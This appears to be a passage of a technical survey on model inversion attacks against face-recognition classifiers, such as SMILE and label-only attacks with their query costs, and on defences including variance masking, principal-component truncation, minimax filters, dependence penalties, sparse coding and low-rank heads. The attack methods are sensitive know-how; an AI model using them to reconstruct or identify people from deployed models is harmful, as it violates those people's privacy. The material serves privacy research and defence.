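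Training the copy is difficult because generated faces resemble some people much more often than others. When Li and colleagues submitted 20,000 generated faces to a classifier of 8,631 people, 66 per cent of those people were never the top match. Doubling the number of faces mostly added matches for people who were already matched often. SMILE therefore starts from a public face recognition network, retrains only its last two layers, and gives more weight to faces whose top match is someone rarely matched.

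The table compares attacks on two classifiers trained on the VGGFace2 dataset, using the better of two generators. The ranges for SMILE cover two kinds of local copy.

| Attack | Queries, one person | Queries, 50 people | Attack accuracy, ResNet-50 | Attack accuracy, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, score-only version | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 45% | 55% |
| RLBMI | 80,000 | 4 million | 63% | 71% |
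| SMILE | 3,500 | 52,500 | 69–74% | 80–90% |
| Plug & Play, with weights | not needed | not needed | 98% | 100% |

At a typical price of $0.001 per call, attacking one person costs $3.50 with SMILE and $120 with Mirror, so a query limit that would have stopped the older attacks may not stop SMILE. With the other generator, SMILE scored 39 to 44 per cent on the ResNet-50 and RLBMI scored 43 per cent, so SMILE's only advantage there was its lower cost. The rates for the rival attacks are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests that each was measured on 49 people, too few for a gap of a few points to mean much. Li and colleagues also found that some of the results counted as successes for RLBMI were badly distorted faces that the scoring classifier accepted with high confidence.

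An attacker who receives only labels from a service can still find out how far an image is from the point where its label changes. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022) presents the first label-only attack that uses a generator. The attacker starts from a latent code whose image already gets the target label, tries codes at a fixed distance around it, and moves away from those that get other labels. Once all these nearby codes get the target label, the attacker repeats the process at a greater distance, and so moves deeper into the class. The results were comparable with those of the leading white-box attacks of the time. The attack also beat one that used scores, which contain more information than labels, so the score-based attack must have left much of that information unused.

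*Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's error rate to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, converts the distances into substitute scores, and trains a decoder on those scores. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) is closer to SMILE. The attacker uses the returned labels to train a generator and local copies of the classifier, then attacks the copies with full access to their weights. This method beat the previous best label-only attack by more than 15 per cent on every benchmark. In *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), the attacker labels public images with the classifier and trains a diffusion model to generate an image for any given label, which avoids a separate search for each person.

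It is unclear how well label-only attacks would work on a large modern system. Li and colleagues point out that the boundary-repulsion and knowledge-transfer attacks were tested on images of 64 × 64 pixels and on classifiers that distinguish at most 1,000 people.

### A likeness is seldom a training record

Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a sketch artist who draws a face from what the model has extracted. They try to recover a person's characteristic features rather than any stored photograph. Their generator also produces backgrounds, which the cropped training photographs didn't contain.

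The reconstructed likeness can also be incomplete, because a classifier needs only enough features to tell one person from the others. If only one man in the training set has a grey beard and round glasses, the classifier may learn little about his chin, and the generator will fill in a chin that may not resemble his.

The attacker's objective also differs from recovering a photograph. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) note in *CALoR* that a classifier rarely gives a real training photograph a score of exactly 1, whereas the attacker pushes the score as close to 1 as possible. The result may be an exaggerated version of the person that scores higher than any real picture.

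Torp and colleagues deleted over 97 per cent of the pixels in each FaceScrub photograph before training. The attack still reached 59 per cent on a ResNet-152, compared with 63 per cent on a classifier of similar test accuracy trained on whole photographs. The remaining pixels were enough to identify a type of face, but the generator must have supplied the missing ones, since the classifier never received them.

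Torp and colleagues also ran the opposite test, shuffling the names so that a network could fit its training data only by memorising individual photographs. The network labelled 99.6 per cent of them correctly, yet inversion failed. They conclude that memorisation doesn't drive this kind of leakage. But shuffling also gives each name a random mixture of faces, with no common likeness for inversion to find. The result shows that these attacks don't retrieve memorised photographs, but leaves open whether another attack could.

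In each of the 27 set-ups that Ho and colleagues re-scored, the judge accepted fewer than 80 per cent of the images as likenesses. However, the scoring classifier accepted about 90 per cent of the failed Plug & Play reconstructions, compared with only 0.9 per cent of strangers' photographs paired with names at random. A failed reconstruction therefore contains something specific to the target's class, even though it doesn't look like the person.

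### When a likeness harms someone

Recovering a likeness does the most harm when each class is one person. Struppek and colleagues give the example of a stolen face-unlocking model that comes without its owner's name. An attacker who recovers the face may be able to identify the phone's owner. If the attacker already knows the name, the face may reveal little new about a celebrity but a good deal about someone with no public photographs.

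An attacker may be able to unlock a face-recognition system with an image in which no human would recognise the owner. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) studies a related case, in which the attacker sees similarity scores between submitted faces and an enrolled one. The attack succeeded against open-source and commercial systems within a practical number of queries, even at thresholds that let only one stranger in a million pass. A defence that only makes reconstructions unrecognisable to humans could therefore hide someone's appearance without preventing an attacker from impersonating them.

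When a class covers many individuals, reconstructing a typical member usually exposes none of them. Plug & Play reached 92 to 95 per cent on classifiers of dog breeds, and Struppek and colleagues say this probably involves no privacy risk. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who has only the label "dog" and can pick any dog from a set of generated images as the representative.

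Medical classes fall in between. GMI reached 71 per cent on a classifier of chest X-rays, where each class was a disease, so a successful image showed what the disease looks like but didn't identify a patient. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* warns that such an image might depict a rare condition. That alone identifies nobody, but the risk of identifying someone grows as the class shrinks. If a hospital trained a class on one patient's scans, a typical image from that class would show that patient.

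## Removing low-variance dimensions and principal components

The simplest way to reduce what a representation reveals about its input is to send less of it. A defender can do this without retraining the classifier by removing the dimensions or principal components that vary least across inputs.

### The two procedures

Variance masking works in the encoder's original coordinates. The defender runs a few thousand typical inputs through the encoder, computes the variance of each coordinate across them, and chooses a share to drop, such as the 60 per cent with the lowest variance. The device then sets those same coordinates to zero in every representation it sends, so an attacker soon knows which ones are missing.

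Principal-component truncation rotates the axes first. Starting from the same table, the defender

1. subtracts the average representation m from every row,
2. computes the covariance matrix of the columns,
3. finds its eigenvectors, which are the principal components, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances along them,
4. keeps the first k components as the columns of a matrix V.

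The device sends the k numbers y = Vᵀ(z − m). If the server's layers expect a vector of the original length, the server or the device computes

ẑ = m + V y

For example, if two-number representations have an average of (0, 0) and their first principal component lies along the diagonal, the representation (3, 1) is reduced to the single number 2.83. The server gets back (2, 2), which no longer contains the difference between the two original coordinates.

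In hyperdimensional computing, engineers first dropped low-variance dimensions to save computation. In *Robust and Scalable Hyperdimensional Computing With Brain-Like Neural Adaptations*, Wang (2023) measures the variance of each entry across the class vectors, because an entry with nearly the same value in every class can't help tell the classes apart. Jalil Piran and colleagues adapted the idea to privacy in DP-HD, but they measure the variance across queries. The two rankings can disagree. For example, an entry that follows the lighting varies a lot between photographs but very little between class vectors, so Wang's rule would drop it and DP-HD's would keep it. A privacy defence should remove details like lighting, so Wang's rule looks like the better one here.

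### When the procedures differ

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the principal components are the coordinates themselves, so both procedures drop the same dimensions. The procedures differ when the coordinates are correlated. In the elongated cloud described at the start, both coordinates had variance 5 and their covariance was 4. If one is masked, the attacker can estimate it as 0.8 times the other. The error is 5 − 4²/5 = 1.8, a normalised error of 0.36, so the attacker recovers most of the masked coordinate. Truncation instead drops the thin direction across the cloud, which no linear estimate can recover from what is left.

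Real representations can be very strongly correlated. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) analyses 3.5 million internal vectors of a language model, each with 4,096 coordinates, using the participation ratio

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

This ratio equals the number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly, and 1 if it all lies along one direction. It was 123, so an attacker who saw only half of the 4,096 coordinates could probably infer much of the other half. The ratio shows where most of the variance lies, but it doesn't prove that the remaining directions are empty.

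A direction's variance is also a poor guide to how much it reveals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that the last 74 of the 784 principal components of handwritten digit images carry less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, because they consist almost entirely of border pixels that are always blank, so dropping them hides nothing. But a coordinate that varies only between 0.500 and 0.501 also has a tiny variance, and unless noise or rounding hides this variation in what the device sends, the attacker can subtract 0.5, multiply by 1,000, and use the coordinate like any other.

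### Choosing how many components to keep

A common way to choose k, the number of principal components to keep, is to fix the share of variance to retain. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), which uses principal components against adversarial examples, does this by adding up the largest eigenvalues. The rule is convenient, but retained variance measures neither accuracy nor leakage. A defender can instead try a range of values of k, retrain the attacker for each, and plot task accuracy and the attacker's success to look for a k at which both are acceptable, though there may not be one.

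In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) provide such curves for 512-number face templates. They used plain truncation as a control for methods that remove gender or ethnicity from a template. For each k, they trained four kinds of attacker on truncated templates, tested them on other people's templates, and reported the most successful. The match rate in the table is the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts when its threshold lets one stranger in a thousand pass.

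| Components kept | Match rate | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (all) | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| 128 | 97.0% | 93.4% |
| 42 | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| 22 | 82.3% | 58.4% |

Dropping three quarters of the components barely lowers the system's match rate, but it gives almost no protection. Leakage falls steeply only once the match rate has begun to fall too. For ethnicity, with four groups and a chance level of 25 per cent, the attacker was right 90.0 per cent of the time with all components, 86.5 per cent with 128 and 35.1 per cent with 22. To bring gender guesses within 2.5 points of the 50 per cent chance level, Öztürk and colleagues had to remove so many components that the system accepted only about 5 per cent of same-person comparisons.

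They also kept k coordinates chosen at random instead of the top k components. This lowered the match rate at every k, but by no more than 6 points, and changed leakage by at most 5 points. They conclude that the number of dimensions matters more than which ones the defender keeps, as long as the choice ignores the attribute labels. This weakens the case for ranking by variance, which is supposed to find the dimensions that carry the private information. However, the test covers attribute inference from face templates, and the results might differ for reconstruction.

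### The DP-HD test

Jalil Piran and colleagues tested masking on their classifier of metal-printing images, which uses hypervectors of 1,000 entries. They zeroed either the entries with the least variance or those with the most:

| Entries zeroed | Classification accuracy | Attacker's normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.08% | 0.25 |
| 60% with least variance | 94.51% | 1.02 |
| 60% with most variance | 78.40% | 1.10 |

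The accuracy column supports using variance to choose which entries to remove. Removing low-variance entries lowers the classifier's accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing the same number of high-variance entries lowers it by about 19.

The error column is much less convincing as evidence of privacy. Jalil Piran and colleagues justify the mask by arguing that low-variance entries contain only information common to all the images. If so, an attacker could learn almost nothing about a particular image from these entries, and removing them should hardly matter. But removing them took the attacker's reconstruction from fairly good to slightly worse than the average image. Removing the high-variance entries had nearly the same effect. The decoder seems to have failed because entries were missing, regardless of which ones.

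Jalil Piran and colleagues don't name the decoder they used for this test or report refitting it to masked hypervectors. The scores suggest they didn't refit it, since a refitted decoder could fall back on the average image, which might explain a score of 1.02 but hardly one of 1.10.

The closed-form decoder from their earlier experiments would fail in this way. It converts each entry into an angle by taking the inverse cosine, so a masked zero becomes 90 degrees. The decoder would then combine 600 false angles with 400 real ones. An attacker who noticed the zeros would leave those entries out.

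The cosine encoder gives another reason for doubt. The cosine is nearly flat around 0 and 180 degrees and steep around 90. If the angle behind an entry varies between images by up to 10 degrees either side of 0, the entry stays between 0.985 and 1. If the angle varies by the same amount around 90 degrees, the entry ranges from −0.17 to 0.17. Each entry measures a random mixture of pixels, but the first is less sensitive to changes in its mixture. To that extent, the mask discards the measurements that are least useful to the attacker.

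Masking may still have given some protection. If the remaining 400 entries are fewer than the pixels in an image, they don't determine the image without a prior. But pictures from one camera inside one machine look similar, so a good prior is easy to learn. A decoder trained on masked hypervectors could therefore have a far lower error.

### What 4,000 entries still determine

How well masking protects the input can depend heavily on the attacker's decoder. For example, the section on hyperdimensional encodings describes a linear encoder that turns 784-pixel digits into 10,000-entry hypervectors. If the defender zeroes 60 per cent of the entries and leaves the rest at full precision, an attacker using least squares can still recover every pixel exactly, because the 4,000 remaining entries far outnumber the pixels. The defender would have to zero more than 92 per cent of the entries to prevent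 exact recovery.

A defender who tested only the averaging decoder would get a very different impression. That decoder divides a sum over all entries by 10,000. After masking, the sum has only 4,000 terms, so each pixel comes back at about 40 per cent of its true brightness. With a mean square pixel value of 0.1, the expected results are:

| Attacker's decoder | Entries used | Squared error | PSNR |
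|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no mask | 10,000 | 0.008 | 21 dB |
| Averaging, still dividing by 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.039 | 14 dB |
| Averaging, dividing by 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.020 | 17 dB |
| Least squares | 4,000 | 0 | no error |

The mask seems to raise the error fivefold. Changing one number in the decoder removes half of that error, and a better decoder removes all of it.

### Masking with one-bit rounding

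In Prive-HD, Khaleghi and colleagues combine a mask with rounding by setting some entries to zero and sending only the sign of each entry. To prune the model itself, they remove entries where the class vector is close to zero, since these add little to the similarity score. In one class of a speech dataset, the 6,000 entries closest to zero supplied only 20 per cent of the score, which helps explain why the model stays accurate after heavy pruning.

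On speech, rounding alone reduced accuracy by 0.5 points, to 92.8 per cent, and accuracy stayed above 91 per cent when they also masked 5,000 of the 10,000 entries. They report that the PSNR of a reconstructed image fell from 23.6 to 13.1 decibels, but that image is a handwritten digit, while the accuracy is for spoken letters. On digits, accuracy dropped abruptly as they masked more entries, which they say rules out heavy pruning. The speech accuracy and the digit PSNR therefore don't describe one system that a defender could deploy.

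The 10.5-decibel fall corresponds to an elevenfold rise in squared error. Khaleghi and colleagues report that rounding alone accounts for a factor of 2.36, or 3.7 decibels. Halving the number of entries should double the crosstalk, which would account for another 3 decibels. That leaves about 4 decibels unexplained. Rounding may degrade digits by more than the reported factor, or the decoder may have kept its old scale after the mask was applied.

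Another of their results suggests that masking has the smaller effect. With rounding and only 1,000 masked entries, the digits were already down to about 15 decibels. Masking 4,000 more entries lowered this by only 2 decibels, close to the 2.6 the crosstalk formula predicts.

Rounding prevents exact recovery because the attacker sees only the sign of each entry, which shows whether a sum of pixels is above or below zero. The attacker needs many of these crude measurements to average out their errors. Masking removes some of those measurements, so it gives a rounded hypervector some protection even when far more entries remain than there are pixels.

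### Why the top components suit an attacker

A further problem with keeping the top principal components is that they allow the most accurate reconstruction, which is clearest when the defender applies the method directly to the inputs. Suppose each input has five uncorrelated features with variances 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4, which total 100. If the defender keeps the top two, the attacker can copy them and fill in the average for the other three, for an error of 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, or 20 per cent of the total. The error would have been 84 per cent if the defender had kept the third and fourth features, and 90 per cent with the last two.

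This holds in general. Of all the ways to compress data linearly to k numbers, the top k principal components allow a linear decoder the smallest mean squared error. The attacker's normalised error is then

1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where d is the number of input dimensions. A defender who follows the usual rule and retains 95 per cent of the variance has guaranteed the attacker a normalised error of 0.05 or better.

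*Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* (2016) points out that anyone with the transform matrix can also map the short code back to an approximate input with little computation. An attacker without the matrix can estimate it from matched pairs of inputs and codes, or compute similar components from public data of the same kind.

If the defender truncates a representation instead of the input, the formula gives the error in the representation, and the resulting error in the image depends on the encoder. A linear hyperdimensional encoder roughly preserves distances between inputs, so the leading components of its hypervectors correspond to those of the images, and the argument applies almost unchanged. In the later layers of a neural classifier, the leading components may instead reflect differences between classes, which would give the defence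 a better chance of working.

Attackers also use principal components, to remove noise. Noise spreads over every direction of a representation, while the information may occupy only a few. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026), an attack on disguised text representations, projects onto the top K of H components before decoding, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about H/K. A defender who adds noise and then drops the low-variance components may be removing some of that noise for the attacker.

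### Three studies on images

Higgins and colleagues used principal components as a baseline for their autoencoder defence. They split a ResNet-50 after its fourth, eighth or twelfth block and computed the components from 1,000 celebrity photographs. They projected each feature map, which they report as 401,408 numbers, onto the leading components and then expanded it back to full size so that the server's layers needed no change. The server's task was to detect whether the person in a photograph wore lipstick, and the adversary tried to infer whether they wore a hat.

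With the network split after the twelfth block, five components were enough for the server to match its original accuracy, while the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. With the split after the eighth, both accuracies rose together as Higgins and colleagues added components, and the method gave little or no protection at any setting. With the split after the fourth, the adversary lost some accuracy but stayed above chance. The method therefore worked only when the user's device ran most of the network, which removes much of the benefit of splitting it.

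The success at the twelfth block is weaker than it appears. To keep the comparison with the autoencoder fair, Higgins and colleagues reused the adversary's existing weights, so the adversary never trained on truncated features. They acknowledge that a strong adversary could train on them, which would give it an advantage over the server. With 200 test photographs, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. Higgins and colleagues did not test reconstruction from truncated features, because their reconstruction attack failed on ResNet-50 even without a defence.

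Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks Against Differentially Private Split Learning*, studied split learning, in which the client and the server train the network together. A malicious server can exploit this by sending back training signals that push the client's encoder towards a representation the server can already decode. Gawron and Stubbings compressed celebrity photographs with four or two principal components before they entered the network, then ran this attack for 100,000 steps. The network's official task was to predict gender.

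The recovered faces were no longer identifiable, although some visible features might still be distinctive of particular people. This protection is firmer than one that relies on a decoder failing, because even an attacker who reverses the network perfectly gets only the compressed photograph and has to guess the rest. However, the evidence is visual, and Gawron and Stubbings don't report how well the network predicted gender from compressed photographs. They warn that heavy compression may make the model too inaccurate, and that the attacker may still infer sensitive properties.

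*Difficulty in estimating visual information from randomly sampled images* (Kitayama, Ono and Kiya, 2020) compares principal components with random projection and with keeping a random set of pixels. The data are 28 × 28-pixel photographs of 38 people, 19 of whom are the targets. The attacker knows the projection and tries four linear decoders. One is the pseudo-inverse, which needs no data. The others are least-squares fits to the targets' own training photographs, to photographs of the other 19 people, or to unrelated pictures, such as dogs and ships.

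Random sampling gave large errors against the pseudo-inverse and against the decoder trained on unrelated pictures. Against both decoders trained on faces, its errors were small, as they were for the other methods, so an attacker who has similar photographs largely removes random sampling's advantage in pixel error. Its large error against the pseudo-inverse is weak evidence of privacy, because that decoder leaves every missing pixel black. For principal components, the pseudo-inverse is the expansion V y, which is already close to the best a linear attacker can do.

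The results for identity were more encouraging. Kitayama and colleagues measured how much less accurate a face classifier was on the reconstructions than on the originals. When the attacker had trained on other people's faces, the reconstructions from random sampling were clearly faces, but with the wrong person's features. The linear decoder had evidently filled the gaps with typical faces. They didn't try a generative attack, which might do better.

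There is less evidence on text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes an attack that, on one commercial embedding model, recovered 47.4 per cent of a set of health-related instructions word for word, apart from minor formatting differences. The paper lists dimensionality reduction only as a defence worth evaluating.

### Private detail in the discarded directions

The defence works if the private detail lies in the directions it removes and nothing that remains reveals it. Rare details are good candidates for this protection. Suppose one photograph in 100 shows a scar, which changes one coordinate from 0 to 1. That coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, while a coordinate that follows the lighting might have a variance of 1. Either procedure drops the scar coordinate and keeps the lighting coordinate. If no other part of the representation changes with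 the scar, no decoder can tell which photograph had one, however much data the attacker collects. Average reconstruction error would hardly reflect this protection, because the scar accounts for so little of the variance.

Dropping a principal component hides its value only if nothing else reveals it. Principal components are uncorrelated, but one may still determine another. Suppose the kept component a takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the dropped component b is 0.1a² minus the average of 0.1a². Their covariance is zero and b has much the smaller variance, so truncation removes b, but an attacker who knows this relationship can still calculate b from a.

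A defender can check both parts of the condition with two decoders. One, trained only on the discarded directions, tests whether they contain the private detail. The other, trained only on the kept directions, tests whether an attacker can still recover it. The defence has worked if the first decoder succeeds and the second does no better than chance. It fails this check for gender in face templates at 22 components, where Öztürk and colleagues' attackers still predicted gender correctly more often than chance. Failure of the second decoder is weaker evidence than success, since a better-trained decoder might recover the detail.

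## Training a smaller representation: bottlenecks, task-directed projections and low-rank heads

Ranking dimensions by variance ignores the labels. A defender can instead decide what to keep by how much it helps the classifier. This requires labels and means training at least a small projection, and often the whole network.

### Projections that keep one label and hide another

Suppose a server has to tell from two-number representations whether people are smiling, and users want to hide their gender. A smile moves the representation by (2, 1) and a neutral expression moves it by (−2, −1). The representation moves by a further (1, 2) for women and (−1, −2) for men. Each number also has random noise with variance 1, and the four combinations of expression and gender are equally common.

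The device may send only one number. The first principal component, which lies along (1, 1), is a poor choice even though it holds 83 per cent of the variance. A smiling man and a neutral woman both project to 0 on it, so the server can classify expression correctly only 75 per cent of the time, and it could infer gender with the same accuracy.

Kung (2017), in *Compressive Privacy*, argues for choosing the projection by its usefulness and its privacy cost together. One form of the objective is to find the direction w that maximises

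(wᵀ S_task w) / (wᵀ (S_within + ρ S_private) w)

S_task measures how far apart the averages of the task classes are, and S_private does the same for the private classes. S_within measures the spread inside each task class, and ρ is the weight the defender gives to privacy. A standard matrix calculation gives the best w without iterative training.

| Direction kept | How the defender chose it | Expression guessed correctly | Gender guessed correctly |
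|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | most variance | 75% | 75% |
| (4, −1) | task only, ρ = 0 | 94% | at most 69% |
| (2, −1) | very high ρ | 91% | 50% |

The last direction is at right angles to (1, 2), so gender has no effect on the number the device sends. Hiding gender lowers accuracy by three points.

For K task classes, S_task has at most K − 1 useful directions, because the class averages span at most K − 1 dimensions. A smile detector needs only one direction, but a classifier that recognises 530 people may need 529, so the method compresses much less when there are many classes.

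The matrices compare only averages. If men's and women's representations had the same average but different spreads, S_private would be zero and the projection would not be optimised to hide gender. Methods that find and project out the directions carrying identity may have a similar weakness. In several general-purpose image encoders, removing a moderate number of these directions stops a linear test from matching faces, but a nonlinear attacker may still succeed.

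### The minimax filter

Hamm (2017), in *Minimax Filter*, measures privacy by how well an attacker's classifier performs instead of by differences between averages. The filter can be a projection or a neural network with weights u. The defender chooses u to solve

min_u [ ρ · min_w f_util(u, w) − min_v f_priv(u, v) ]

Here f_util is the loss of a task classifier with weights w that reads the filter's output, and f_priv is the loss of an attacker with weights v who tries to infer the private attribute from the same output. Both are trained to minimise their loss, so both terms contain a minimum. The minus sign makes the defender prefer filters that leave even the best attacker with a high loss. A higher ρ gives the task more importance relative to privacy.

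For example, suppose filter A gives a task loss of 0.20 and an attacker's loss of 0.69, the loss from giving each gender a probability of one half. Filter B gives losses of 0.10 and 0.40. With ρ = 1, the objective is −0.49 for A and −0.30 for B, so the defender picks A. With ρ = 5, the values are 0.31 and 0.10, so the defender picks B.

The minimum over v matters because a filter can easily defeat a fixed attacker. If the attacker reads a positive number as "woman", a filter that flips the sign makes nearly every guess wrong, and the attacker's loss goes far above 0.69. But a retrained attacker learns to read a negative number as "woman" instead. In practice, the defender alternates between updating the attacker and updating the filter. If the attacker gets too few updates or its network is too simple, the filter will look better than it is.

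Hamm tested the filter on facial expressions, emotion in speech and activities recorded by motion sensors. Compared with earlier methods, it had similar or higher accuracy on the intended task and lower accuracy, often much lower, when used to infer private information.

Neither Kung's projection nor the minimax filter protects an attribute that the defender hasn't named. Suppose wearing glasses shifts the representation in the example along (2, −1). The high-privacy projection transmits that entire shift, because the defender named only gender as private. Adding glasses to the private labels would help, but an attacker may want to infer age, illness or another attribute the defender has no labels for.

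Even an attribute that the defence is told to hide can remain exposed through the task itself. If 70 per cent of smiling people in the data are women and 70 per cent of the others are men, anyone who learns whether a person is smiling can guess their gender correctly 70 per cent of the time. No filter can prevent this while letting the server detect smiles perfectly.

### Narrow layers trained against a decoder

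To protect attributes nobody has named, a defender can train against an attacker who tries to rebuild the whole input. With an encoder E, a head H and a decoder D, the objective becomes

min_{E, H} [ average of loss(H(E(x)), label) − λ · min_D average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖² ]

where λ is the weight given to privacy. A bottleneck makes the defender's task easier. A feature map with 128 channels on an 8 × 8 grid has 8,192 numbers, more than the 3,072 values in a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels. A layer that reduces it to 8 channels leaves 512 numbers. Small changes to the picture in at least 2,560 independent directions then have no effect on those numbers, to a first approximation.

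Li, Rakin and colleagues (2022) use both ideas in *ResSFL*, a defence for split learning with many clients. The server receives representations from the first round of training onward, before any client has learned a resistant encoder. ResSFL therefore starts clients with the weights of an encoder already trained against a strong decoder, which also spares them the computationally heavy part of the adversarial training.

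On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes, ResSFL raised the attacker's mean squared error from 0.005 to 0.050. Accuracy was 67.5 per cent, about one point lower than without the defence. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the variance of these pictures is about 0.07, so the normalised error rose from roughly 0.07 to 0.7. The attacker does much worse than before, but still better than guessing the average. Squared error gives little weight to small details, so training against this decoder may leave a line of text or a scar in the representation.

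Osia, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) combine fine-tuning, principal components and noise in *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics*. In one of their tests of split inference from a phone, the server's task is to recognise gender, and the person's identity is private.

They fine-tune the encoder on pairs of photographs. If d is the distance between the two representations, the loss for a pair is

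d², if both belong to the same class

max(0, q − d)², if they belong to different classes

where q is the distance the defender wants between classes. All women's representations move towards one another, as do all men's, so differences between individuals shrink.

Fine-tuning also makes principal components a better tool for removing identity while keeping gender. Suppose identity contributes a variance of 9 along one direction and gender contributes 1 along another. Keeping only the first principal component would then preserve identity and discard gender. If fine-tuning makes the identity differences ten times smaller, their variance falls to 0.09, and the first component now preserves gender instead.

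Without truncation or noise, an attacker could multiply the identity coordinate by ten to undo the shrinking. Truncation removes that coordinate, and noise is meant to hide traces of identity in what remains. Osia and colleagues report that fine-tuning greatly reduces unnecessary information with little extra processing. However, Qiu and colleagues tested a defence based on paired networks on early-layer features and found that it gave little protection against their progressive attack.

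### Penalties on dependence

A defender can also leave out the decoder and penalise the statistical dependence between the input and what the network computes from it. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) describes a shift in split inference towards such defences, which try to design the best possible information bottleneck. It argues that these defences extend earlier findings but add little to the theory of why inversion works.

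MID, which Wang, Zhang and Jia (2021) proposed in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, minimises

average task loss + λ · I(X; Ŷ)

The mutual information I(X; Ŷ) is how much, on average, seeing the model's output Ŷ reduces uncertainty about the input X. It is hard to calculate for a neural network, so the defender makes an internal layer random and penalises an upper limit on the information passing through it. For each input, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate, then draws the coordinate from that normal distribution. Each coordinate adds

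½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

to the penalty. A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 costs 2.3 units, or 3.3 bits. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers the cost to 1.2 bits, and a coordinate that always has μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and costs nothing. The classifier therefore pays for every coordinate it uses precisely.

The penalty can't reach zero in an accurate classifier. A face recogniser that identifies 1,000 equally common people without error must output log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information about the input. Those bits are about identity, which is also what a model-inversion attacker wants to learn about. A large λ reduces both this information and accuracy.

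BiDO, from *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), adds a reward to address this conflict. It minimises

task loss + λₓ Σ d(X, Zⱼ) − λ_y Σ d(Zⱼ, Y)

where Zⱼ is the output of layer j, Y is the label and d measures dependence. One choice for d is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which asks whether examples that are similar in one respect are also similar in another. For a batch of just two photographs it reduces to

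HSIC = (1 − k)(1 − s)

where k is the similarity of the two images and s is the similarity of their representations, both between 0 and 1.

For two photographs of the same person in different lighting, with k = 0.2, the penalty is λₓ · 0.8 · (1 − s), and there is no reward because the labels are identical. Training can lower the penalty only by making the representations more alike, which removes information about the lighting. For photographs of two different people, the reward is λ_y · (1 − s). If λ_y is larger than λₓ, the reward outweighs the penalty and training pushes the representations apart.

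BiDO thus discards differences within a class and keeps differences between classes. This suits a defence against feature reconstruction, which must also hide lighting and background. It is less clearly a defence against model inversion, because the network retains what all photographs of one person share. Torp and colleagues also dispute that lowering dependence is what protects training data.

NoPeek, the only defence that greatly weakened the progressive attack, also penalises dependence between input and representation. These methods need no private labels, but the defender has to retrain the network and tune the penalty weights.

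### Sparse coding

Sparse coding keeps many coordinates available but uses only a few for each input. Given an input x and a matrix Φ whose columns are small patterns, the layer finds the code a that minimises

½ ‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

If the patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, the layer takes the dot product of x with each pattern, moves each result towards zero by λ, and sets any result smaller than λ in magnitude to zero. With λ = 0.5, the results (3.0, 0.4, −0.2, 1.1) become (2.5, 0, 0, 0.6). The coordinates set to zero depend on the input, unlike in variance masking, which zeroes the same coordinates for every input.

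The positions of the zeros are therefore informative. There are about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 active coordinates out of 1,000, so the positions alone could carry up to 282 bits. The objective also favours codes that approximate the input when multiplied by Φ, so someone who sees the code and knows Φ can compute Φa to get a rough reconstruction without training a decoder, although a high λ removes fine detail from it.

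Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024) tested networks with such layers in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*. Across five datasets, the networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of other defended networks and made reconstructions worse by factors of 1.1 to 18.3. These factors combine several measures, so they are hard to compare. For example, PSNR is logarithmic, so a fall from 20 to 18.2 decibels is a factor of only 1.1 but means a rise of about 50 per cent in squared error.

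### The low-rank head

All the methods above act on the encoder or on what it sends. A low-rank head instead limits how much of the representation can affect the scores. An ordinary head with N inputs and m classes computes

s = Wz + b

where W has m rows and N columns. The defender replaces W with two smaller matrices, C with r rows and N columns, and A with m rows and r columns:

s = A(Cz) + b

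Whatever values training gives them, the product AC has rank at most r. All m scores depend on the r numbers in Cz.

This idea first appeared in CALoR, the defence by Yu and colleagues, alongside changes that lower the classifier's confidence and make its gradients harder to follow. The revised paper, *Rank Matters*, puts the low rank at the centre and calls the method LoFt, for low-rank feature filtering. As *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* describes it, LoFt compresses the head's input, passes the result through the function tanh, and classifies from that alone:

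s = A tanh(Cz) + b

For a face recogniser with N = 2,048 and m = 530, an ordinary head has 1,085,440 weights, while a low-rank head with r = 30, chosen for illustration, has 77,340. More importantly, the ordinary head has a separate row of 2,048 weights for each person, which an attacker can use to work out how to change the representation to raise that person's score. The low-rank head has only 30 weights specific to each person. The gradient of any score with respect to z is a mixture of the same 30 rows of C, so a search for any of the 530 people can pull the representation only in combinations of those 30 directions.

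A smaller example shows how this might make a reconstruction look less like the target. Suppose one coordinate of z represents a beard and another represents glasses, and r = 1 with C = (1, 1), so the head receives only their sum. If the target has a beard but no glasses, an attacker who wants a sum of 1 can add a beard, add glasses, or add half of each. All three produce the same score, so the attacker can't use it to tell which is right.

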